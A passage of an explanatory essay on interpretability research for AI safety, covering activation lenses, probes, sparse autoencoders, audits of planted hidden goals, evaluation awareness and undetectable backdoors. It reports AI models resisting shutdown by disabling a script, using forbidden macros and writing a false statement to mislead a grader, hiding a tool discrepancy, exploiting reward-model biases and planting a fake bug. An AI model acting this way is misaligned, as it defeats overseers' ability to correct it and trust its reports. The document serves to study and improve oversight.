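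Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations made up of a few such word directions the J-space. When they split the model's representation of a concept into a J-space part and a remainder, the J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped in a different concept. Swapping only the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping only the much larger remainder. This comparison is more convincing than the J-space result alone, because a lens built to find words that affect the output was likely to find directions that change what a model says.

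Information outside the J-space still affects behaviour. In one test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the passage's language as French, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. In another test, the model ended lines at about the right length even though no character count appeared in the J-space. The count appeared only when a question required it.

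Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The important point for safety is that a model can report only some of the information it uses. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to plant a fake one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" before the model had written any word suggesting deception. Another model had a hidden goal of pleasing the biased systems that graded it in training. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23, and neither appeared for a normal version of the model.

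These catches are impressive, but the researchers knew what the second model was hiding, and most of the other words on its list were ordinary, such as "assistant" and "chat". The lens also shows single tokens but not how they relate to one another, so "user", "lie" and "danger" could mean that the model plans to lie or that it suspects the user of lying. Well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as choosing where to end a line does. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough.

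### Written reasoning as an explanation

Chain of thought is the easiest high-level explanation to read. It can contain whole arguments, who the model thinks it is talking to, and why it chose one plan over another. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a version of OpenAI's o3-mini for writing insecure code, its reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona, while the original model's reasoning more often referred to its role as ChatGPT. The written reasoning and the activations both support the explanation that the model took on a different persona.

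A model can also use writing to carry out part of its computation. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at solving school mathematics problems directly. It did considerably better when it could write out the steps, probably because the text held intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. If a task is too long for a model to complete without writing out steps, the steps it writes are more likely to be ones it needs.

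Even so, the reasoning can look complete while leaving out what decided the answer. For Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are old now, and these rates may not hold for newer ones.

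A model's account of its own methods can also be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its circuit had instead estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. The model had presumably learned to add separately from learning how people explain addition.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar gap in Sonnet 4.5's stated opinions. They asked the model to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer so that it favored the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option, while the lens showed a strong "BUT" that did not appear in the answer. Developers who read only the argument would see no sign of the conflict.

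A chain of thought that describes a plan to deceive someone is good evidence of a problem, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of safety.

### Translating activations into sentences

Several newer methods try to combine the detail of written reasoning with access to the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues describe three kinds. Researchers can insert an activation into a prompt and have the model itself describe it. They can train a model to answer questions about activations, as in LatentQA, which Barez and colleagues cover. Or they can train one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description.

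A sentence can express relations that a list of words can't, such as "the model thinks the user is lying". But the translator is also a language model, and it may add information that was never in the activation. For example, it might describe an activation that represents only Dallas as "a city in Texas", adding the state from its own training. This would be worse for questions about deception, since a translator trained on many stories about scheming AI systems could turn a vague sign of conflict into a detailed plot.

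Rebuilding the activation from its description is a useful check, but it can miss invented details. If "Dallas" is enough to rebuild the activation accurately, "Dallas, a city in Texas" may score equally well even if the translator invented the extra words. A better check is to change the original model. If the description is right to mention Texas, replacing Texas with California inside the model should change a later answer that depends on the state. Researchers could also test the translator on activations from a model that never learned the fact in question, to see whether it still states that fact. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens less prone to invention than such translators because it calculates its words from the model's own weights, although it conveys much less information.

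### What top-down methods miss

Researchers who look for an honesty direction have already decided that honesty matters, and they won't find a danger for which they didn't think to write contrasting examples. Lu and colleagues covered 275 roles, but they wrote the list with help from another language model and expect the list to omit some kinds of character. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem. Even without the misalignment test, using only the training examples, they found the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones among the 100 features that had increased most. But they already knew how to recognise these personas, and they needed the test to show which features affected behaviour.

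A direction may also measure something other than the concept it is named for. Zou and colleagues' lie detector responded when a model was merely considering the consequences of lying. Their immorality indicator responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and they acknowledge that it may not reliably track intent. This is the same problem as the gun detector's, at a higher level of abstraction. Contrasting prompts help remove the effect of a statement's subject, but the direction can still reflect any other difference between the two runs. For example, a model told to lie is also following an odd instruction, which a model lying for its own reasons would not be doing.

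A direction in a model's activations can classify a concept accurately but have little effect on the model's behavior. Zou and colleagues compared methods of finding a direction for how desirable a situation is. The direction that classified situations best had almost no effect when they used it to steer the model. It correlated with the concept, but the model hardly used it.

Steering vectors also do not always work on new inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2024) found that a vector's effect varied greatly from one input to another, even among inputs like those used to compute it. Many vectors still worked when the prompts changed, but those for several concepts failed after reasonable changes. One likely reason is that an ordinary steering vector pushes every input in the same direction. On TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues'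 fixed vector raised the smallest Llama 2 chat model's score only from 31.0% to 34.1%. A vector recomputed for each input raised it to 47.9%, but required more than three times as much computation.

The meaning of a direction can depend on the character a model is playing. Beckmann and Butlin describe recent work in which a direction separating true from false claims changed with the persona. If a model plays a conspiracy theorist, a truth probe might track what the conspiracy theorist believes. That might be good enough to predict what the character will say next, but it would be a poor way to find out what the model knows.

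Another risk of psychological words is that they suggest more than the experiments show. Zou and colleagues call a model "dishonest" when it gives a popular misconception a higher probability than an answer that its activations mark as true, but the model might simply be predicting what people usually write. Similarly, Anthropic wrote that Claude without its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". But in the paper's experiments, the model became worse at multi-step reasoning, summaries and sonnets, and could still pick the odd one out and answer multiple-choice questions about facts.

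Gurnee and colleagues distinguish access to information from subjective experience and take no position on the latter. They also point out that a transformer has no direct equivalent of the loops that keep information in a brain's workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) address consciousness directly. An auditor can use the lens without deciding whether the model is conscious, but should treat a word such as "panic" as a label for something that affects behaviour, and not assume that everything true of human panic is true of it.

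### When the high-level account breaks down

When a high-level explanation makes a failed prediction, researchers can sometimes fix it by adding another high-level variable instead of studying neurons. For example, the angel and the demon have similar positions on the Assistant Axis but behave differently, so distance from the assistant can't be the only variable that matters. A second variable for good and evil might explain the difference. In Woodward's terms, researchers should look for high-level variables that make the remaining details irrelevant, and study those details when they can't find such variables.

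Low-level work is more useful when a direction detects a concept well but is poor at steering the model's behaviour. The model might reach the answer by a second route, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, or the direction might only be correlated with the real cause. Tracing which parts of the model write to the direction and which read from it could distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues say that deeper study, perhaps of circuits, may be necessary to explain how their persona features interact to produce behaviour.

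It can also explain why a high-level method works. Beckmann and Butlin note that some kinds of training can add the same vector to a model's activations on every input. If that vector points towards a persona, training and steering are the same operation, which helps to explain how a few thousand examples of bad code can change a model's answers about money. They also report that steering towards a persona works best in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones. This fits the idea that a persona helps to select later steps, and it shows developers where to intervene.

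Gurnee and colleagues found something similar for verbal reports. About 1% of the attention heads in the middle layers seem to specialise in passing J-space content between tokens. When the researchers put a concept into the model's activations and asked what it noticed, it named the concept in 54% of trials. Disabling those heads lowered the rate to 9%, but disabling the same number of random heads did not lower it. An auditor who saw only that the model had stopped reporting the concept might conclude that it was gone.

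The two approaches often depend on each other. Wang and colleagues traced a behaviour to a character using an SAE, a tool researchers developed for working upwards from small parts. They say the SAE let them progress faster than simpler kinds of representation engineering, because it gave them a list of candidate concepts when they didn't yet know which one to look for.

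## Does looking inside beat simpler methods on safety tasks?

Wang and colleagues needed an SAE because they did not know in advance which concept to look for. In many safety tasks the concept is known from the start, and critics object that a simpler method then works as well. The mild version of this objection is that simple internal tools, such as probes, can replace complicated ones. The severe version is that developers don't need internal tools at all, because they can read a model's text and change its prompts. Direct comparisons since 2025 support the mild version fairly strongly and the severe version only for some tasks.

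### Spotting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open chat models. They took harmful prompts from one public collection and harmless ones from another, and disguised many of them. Jailbreaks made some harmful requests look innocent, while other prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to count the words in it. The researchers trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

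They expected SAEs to have an advantage on the new jailbreaks. An ordinary probe can use every number in the model's activations, so it may learn incidental patterns in the training prompts. A probe restricted to a few SAE features, for concepts such as danger or violence, should be less likely to do this.

The ordinary probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

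Some of the useful information was missing from the SAEs altogether. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.05 on new ones. The loss on new prompts matters more because a monitor has to work on jailbreaks that nobody has seen before.

The SAEs did help to clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets. Across many datasets, their SAE probes rarely beat simpler methods, and did so mainly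 when many of the training labels were wrong. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

SAEs have also done badly at changing what models do. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering two Gemma models, prompting worked better than every method that changed the models' activations, and SAEs were not competitive. Smith and colleagues cut back their SAE research because of results like these as well as their own.

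A probe also looks inside the model, though, so the fact that it beat SAEs supports only the mild objection. Smith and colleagues did not compare the probe with a second language model that reads each prompt. A second model might be just as accurate, but it has to process the whole text again. The probe needs only a few thousand extra multiplications per token, which could make it the better choice for monitoring every conversation.

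### Explaining what a model did

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a case where looking inside the model was unnecessary. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The terminal also contained the shutdown script, and the model sometimes disabled it, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looks like self-preservation.

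The model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction to follow. It could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. When the researchers added that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model allowed the shutdown every time.

The model's response to the new prompt is better evidence than its chain of thought, which might have left out the real reason. If the model had been determined to keep running, a clearer instruction should not have been enough to stop it from resisting. But the explanation does not cover every model. In follow-up tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

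*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of prompt experiments to test internal tools. In one, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the call randomNum(10, 2). In 26 of 30 answers, it wrote that the function returned numbers from 2 to 9, although the true range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the original names had caused it.

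The researchers then showed an AI agent the conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Some agents could also consult one of three internal tools up to five times. The tools were an SAE with labelled features, an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences without needing a question. These are the agents' AUROC scores on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma:

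| Agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any agent, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, or after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings.

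The agents did use the tools' output. With the NLA, Opus was more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could already see these in the conversation. In a sample of 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour, the descriptions included the causal link in only three.

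Sometimes the descriptions misled the agent. When asked about the goals of streamers on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which nobody had mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the agent concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc for his fame and that changing the default would make no difference. Changing it did affect the result. The agent without the NLA noticed where the name came from and answered correctly.

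Activation oracles may not be reading the activations at all. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and that many apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation. The researchers also asked an oracle about facts that a Qwen model had learned to censor, and report in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that it answered more readily without any activations. The oracle was a retrained Qwen model, so it had already learned the facts.

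Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents change anything inside the model, because an agent that could intervene might run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore evidence against tools that only read activations, but weak evidence about steering or swaps. The questions could also be answered without internal tools, by editing the prompt and seeing what happens. Internal tools should matter more when no clean edit exists, for example when developers ask whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested caused a model to behave well. Still, we have less reason to trust a tool on questions with uncheckable answers if it can't improve predictions that we can check.

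### Finding a planted goal

Internal tools have done better on models that researchers trained to misbehave. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers in training. One invented bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

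Four teams who knew none of this looked for the problem. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal using a mixture of SAEs, prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

This is weaker evidence for looking inside than it seems, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. The incriminating documents were in that data, and searching it by meaning was competitive with using an SAE. An SAE trained on the same documents may have been mostly a complicated way of searching them.

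Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of access in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They had AI agents audit the same model with different sets of tools, and trained their NLA and SAE on general text that did not include the invented study. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

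Agents with an NLA could do this without any training data. Typically, an agent would ask the model for a recipe, get one with chocolate, and use the NLA to describe activations from the answer. Some of the descriptions mentioned known biases of reward models. SAEs did not reliably help, because they had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

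The NLA helped when agents had no documents to search. It added nothing when they had only the part of the training data that contained the invented study, because searching that part was enough. It helped again when they had all the training data, because they mostly searched the later stages, where the study did not appear.

The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained the model's knowledge of the study. That would also be true in a real audit, but this overlap makes it harder to tell how much of the NLA's output came from the activations and how much from its own weights. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a later layer described specific biases but not reward models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that long training made NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

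A simpler internal method can sometimes do better than these translators. Researchers feed random text to versions of a model from before and after it was retrained on a narrow topic, then subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference often reveals the topic. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this method beat both oracles and NLAs on average at working out how researchers had made models misaligned. Looking inside clearly helped on this task, since NLAs also scored well above an agent that could only talk to the models.

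Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing reason why tools that succeed on planted behaviour failed on their own test. An auditor would notice if the activations represented reward models when a user asked for an omelette, but not if they represented a maximum when a user asked about code with a parameter called "max". Narrow retraining tends to leave concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt. Nobody knows whether a dangerous goal that emerged gradually during ordinary training would stand out in the same way.

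### When the model suspects a test

The clearest practical success for internal tools is Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised tests of its behaviour, so its good results were hard to interpret. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained its low rate of deception.

The AI news site Transformer reports in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how the model would behave without this suspicion. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that they suppressed it using both SAE features and steering vectors. The vectors came from contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. After this suppression,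 the model mentioned being tested less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Google DeepMind's team summarises these results as a rise in misbehaviour from 0% to roughly 8%.

The rise does not mean Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave 8% of the time in real use, because the tests were contrived. The steering vector might also have contained something besides evaluation awareness. If it pushed the model slightly towards misbehaviour, the rate could have risen even if the model's suspicion that it was being tested had never held it back. Google DeepMind's team doubts this happened but thinks researchers should check for it.

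The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, released with the model, gives a milder account than the two percentages suggest. Even with its evaluation awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, and usually better. The features Anthropic identified explained only a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour between trials. Anthropic also points out that the model need not have been deceiving anyone, because recognising a test might simply have reminded it of its principles.

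The audit therefore weakened the evidence from the tests without showing that the model was dangerous. It would have been hard to learn this without looking inside the model. Developers could try to write tests that the model does not recognise, but Sonnet 4.5 could tell when a language model had written the text, which rules out most of the easy ways to write them. They could also ask the model whether it thinks it is being tested, but its answer would not show how it would behave if it believed otherwise.

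This problem has grown since. Anthropic did not publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, released soon after Sonnet 4.5, because the model so often recognised them as tests, according to its system card, as quoted by Willison. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs mentioned the possibility of being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models. Developers learn little from running more tests of the same kind on a model that often identifies them as possible tests.

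### What internal evidence changed in 2026

Anthropic has used interpretability tools in several audits since then. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, it used an NLA to look for evaluation awareness that the model did not mention. The NLA described 50 random tokens from each answer, and researchers counted the answer as aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in more than 5% of answers on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those it never voiced suspicion. The rate was 4% for real coding sessions at Anthropic, and both flagged sessions were about designing tests.

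These percentages do not measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. Each answer has 50 descriptions that could flag it, so a false alarm on one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of answers. The measure is more useful for comparisons. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote 11 sets of prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same for every set.

The NLA also helped researchers fix a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it answered in Russian. The researchers suspected a problem in the training data, and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

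An auditor might have thought of this without the NLA. Karvonen and colleagues described the fault to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. Opus 4.1 gave the right cause as its first guess in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 did so in three of ten, and included it among its first three guesses in six. The two models also often guessed what the NLA had revealed in three other published cases. The NLA may still help an auditor choose between guesses, but it failed at this in the prompt experiments.

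In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of 491. Opus 4.6 used it but reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and registered the discrepancy only as it gave its answer. A circuit diagram also showed that the early calculation outweighed the calculator's result. This internal evidence supported a less worrying explanation than a plan to deceive, which an auditor who had only the answer might have suspected. The model had still hidden the discrepancy from the user.

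In a more worrying example, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (shortcuts that run several commands at once). It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the line was meant to mislead whatever system would grade the work, though the model wrote nothing about this purpose. The false statement was already visible in the code, so the NLA only added evidence about the model's reasons for it.

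Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 likewise uses internal evidence to argue that Mythos 5 knew some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, the card also reports that about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded in coding tasks where models were likely to try to fool the grader. This awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work, not the code itself. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly.

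Internal evidence has therefore mostly changed how Anthropic explains its models' behaviour and how far it trusts its tests. The company raised its official estimate of the risk because of how models behaved. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low" because it is less certain after incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had already discussed this reason in its August 2026 Risk Report.

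It is also hard to tell how much the internal tools added to these reports. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, point out that most of the case studies do not show what an auditor would have concluded from the conversation alone. They recommend treating any causal claim based on reading activations as only suggestive until someone tests it with an intervention. For example, the claim that a model thought a forbidden action was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the action if it had thought it was illegitimate.

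### Keeping score

Lessons like these led Google DeepMind's team to take a pragmatic approach, trying the simplest methods first and scoring them on proxy tasks. Success on a good proxy task would convince researchers that they had moved closer to the real goal, such as catching a scheming model. Researchers can also explore without a proxy task, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for one.

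The team's best argument comes from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful in practice. The team learned more from the test on harmful requests. It acknowledges that proxies can mislead too. For example, a lie detector that only catches models that openly write that they are about to lie could get a perfect score and still miss every strategic deception.

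Critics reply that judging research by task performance favours controlling models over understanding them. A steering vector can change how often a model misbehaves without anyone learning how the model works. Research can also discover something true about a model without improving any score, and such research will tend to disappear if it has to beat a simple method on a task to continue. The Sonnet 4.5 audit shows that the worry is reasonable, because Anthropic's researchers said afterwards that they did not yet understand the mechanism behind the effect.

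The team answers that proxy tasks can also measure understanding, for example when researchers have to predict what an intervention will do or find a planted goal. This seems right. Karvonen and colleagues scored explanations only by whether they helped to predict behaviour, and the internal tools did worse on that test than they usually do at control. The answer is less satisfying for discoveries that might take years to become useful, which is part of a wider dispute over basic science.

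### Which levels won

The results look less contradictory when they are sorted by the kind of description that each method uses:

| Task | What worked best | What lost or added little |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful requests | One direction in the activations (a probe) | SAE features |
| Explaining resistance to shutdown | Written reasoning and a reworded prompt | Nobody needed internal tools |
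| Predicting the effect of prompt edits | The conversation | Oracles, NLAs and SAE features |
| Finding a planted goal without training data | Activations translated into sentences (an NLA) | SAE features |
| Finding a planted goal with the right documents | Searching the text | An NLA |
| Testing a model that suspects a test | One direction in the activations (a steering vector) | SAE features did no better |

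A single direction works best when researchers already know the concept and want to detect it or change it. The direction does not have to explain anything, and because it is simple, testing it is easy and takes few resources. When researchers can run the experiment they want by editing a prompt, the model's text is usually enough. Sentences from an NLA are most useful when nobody knows what to look for and the hidden concept is out of place.

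Methods based on neurons and circuits are not among the best performers, partly because few researchers have included them in such comparisons. In the calculator case, a circuit confirmed an explanation that a higher-level tool had suggested. Low-level descriptions might do better at the task where all the other methods failed. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain the information that one thing caused another, and that finding it may require access to the weights or circuits.

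## Could interpretability ever show that a model is safe?

Interpretability tools have done best on audits where there was something to find. An auditor who suspects a hidden goal can test the idea, for example by changing the relevant activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. An auditor who finds nothing has no such idea to test, and can't tell from the results whether the model is harmless or the tools missed the danger.

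### Nanda's change of mind

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. In a 2025 essay, he argued that current research would not produce such safeguards for systems far more intelligent than people. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Tools such as SAEs miss part of what a model represents, and researchers misread some of what the tools do find. Researchers have no ground truth for what a model computes, so they have to judge their progress by proxies. Models also seem to have a long tail of messy heuristics, such as special cases and half-learned patterns, alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that important abilities like deception belong to the cleaner structure, but he isn't sure. Nobody knows whether people would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99%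 of a model before they could rule out deception. Barez and colleagues add that models may come to compute in ways that a given tool cannot read.

Nanda also accuses interpretability's defenders of demanding rigour only from black-box methods. They point out that a deceptive model could pass behavioural tests, but rarely ask whether internal tools could meet the same standard. This criticism is fair against anyone who calls interpretability the only reliable method, though Nanda later noted that Amodei's essay doesn't go that far. Even if both kinds of method are unreliable, a model's internals are probably harder to fake than its answers, which is a good reason to use internal tools as well as behavioural tests.

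One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and wouldn't have to prove that the other 0.1% was free of deception. Nanda replied that a reconstruction can preserve more than people understand, for example in the exact strengths of its features. The reconstructed model might also be much less capable, as GPT-4 was when researchers replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them.

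### What an empty search is worth

Suppose auditors report that they found no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computation. Barez and colleagues use this hypothetical case to warn that the circuit may be in the other 70%. (They assume that somebody can measure the 30%, although the figure would depend on whether one counts neurons, features or effects on the model's predictions.)

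How reassuring the report is depends partly on what people believed beforehand. Let $p$ be the earlier chance that the model has such a circuit, $c$ the share that the auditors examined, and $r$ the chance that they recognise the circuit if they examine it. If the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere and the auditors raise no false alarms, then

$$P(\text{circuit exists} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{p\,(1 - cr)}{1 - p\,cr}$$

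With $p$ at 10%, $c$ at 30% and perfect recognition, the chance falls only to 7.2%. Examining 99% of the model would lower it to 0.1%. But if the auditors recognise only 80% of the dangerous circuits they look at, examining 99% of the model lowers it only to 2.3%. So examining more of a model is not enough if auditors can't tell which parts are dangerous.

These figures assume that the circuit is a single part in one place. The AI that evaded the biology lab's checks used four ordinary parts to do it. If four such parts are scattered at random, the chance that all of them are in the examined 30% is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

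Auditors start where danger seems likely rather than searching at random, which could make their search much better than these figures suggest, or worse. In another of Barez and colleagues' examples, a team studies the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. It finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer, but features with harmless labels are causing the deception.

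A model may also have backup routes to the same answer. Suppose one route adds 5 to the score of a lie, a second adds 4 only when the first is inactive, and the honest answer scores 2. The lie still wins by 4 to 2 if an auditor removes only the first route, and by 5 to 2 if the auditor removes only the second. An auditor who tested one route at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both would make the model answer honestly. Ordinary behaviour can have this kind of redundancy too. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had two internal routes from "Dallas" to "Austin".

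### Combining imperfect checks

Nanda recommends using several imperfect checks together. Suppose a probe and a second model that reads the chain of thought each miss 20% of dangerous cases. If both check every case and either can raise the alarm, a case gets through only when both miss it:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{probe misses}) \times P(\text{reader misses} \mid \text{probe misses})$$

If a probe and a reader each miss 20% of cases and their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same cases, the pair misses 20%, and the second check adds nothing. If the reader misses half of the cases the probe misses, the pair misses 10%.

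The 4% also depends on how developers arrange the checks. To save computation, they may use the reader only on cases that the probe flags. Both checks then have to catch a dangerous case, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time if their errors are independent. The pair now misses 36% of dangerous cases, more than either check alone. Developers can reduce the number of misses by making the probe flag many more cases, but then they have to run the reader more often.

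Five independent checks that each miss 20% of dangerous models would together miss only 0.03%, which would meet Nanda's standard. But if 2% of dangerous models can defeat all five, perhaps because researchers developed every check on the same kinds of planted flaw, adding more checks of the same sort can't bring the miss rate below 2%. To justify a figure of 99.9%, developers would have to show that fewer than one dangerous model in 1,000 can defeat every check, and they have far too few confirmed examples of dangerous models to show that.

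Nanda's best argument for keeping interpretability is that an internal check and a behavioural one probably share fewer blind spots than two behavioural ones. A check that is no more accurate than the others still helps if it makes different mistakes. But many methods could fail together as models improve. In *returning to arc*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of alignment, expects monitoring and control methods to break down once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. The director estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

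### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Another objection comes from cryptography. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes two ways to hide one in a classifier. The first uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model changes its answer when an input contains a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find any input on which the altered model and the original differ, so testing is not a practical way to detect the backdoor. An auditor who can read the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

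The second method removes that chance by tampering with the random numbers the learning algorithm uses. Even someone with the complete network then cannot feasibly tell whether it has a backdoor. This depends on cryptographic assumptions, such as that certain problems about finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice (a regular grid of points) are too hard to solve. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models.

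*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Charbel-Raphaël's post, accepts the mathematics and grants that a deceptive model the size of GPT-3 could, in principle, hide its deception from any friendly AI that fits in the universe. But it argues that trained networks are not worst cases, because training finds learnable algorithms, which are unlikely to be as hard to decipher as possible. Similarly, no method can verify every possible program, but engineers still verify important software, including versions of the Linux kernel.

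The reply seems right about dangers that arise by accident. Training improves a network in small steps, and a signature check that is almost right is useless, so the early steps toward one would bring little improvement. The comparison with software is weaker, because engineers can write programs to be easy to verify, and developers don't train language models that way. The reply also doesn't help against a saboteur, who would plant a worst case on purpose. The cryptographic results therefore rule out a detector that works on every possible network, but not one that works on networks trained without sabotage.

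### Shorter proofs through understanding

If a model has few enough possible inputs, you can prove how accurate it is by testing it on every one. This requires no understanding of the model, but it quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether an explanation of a model could shorten the proof.

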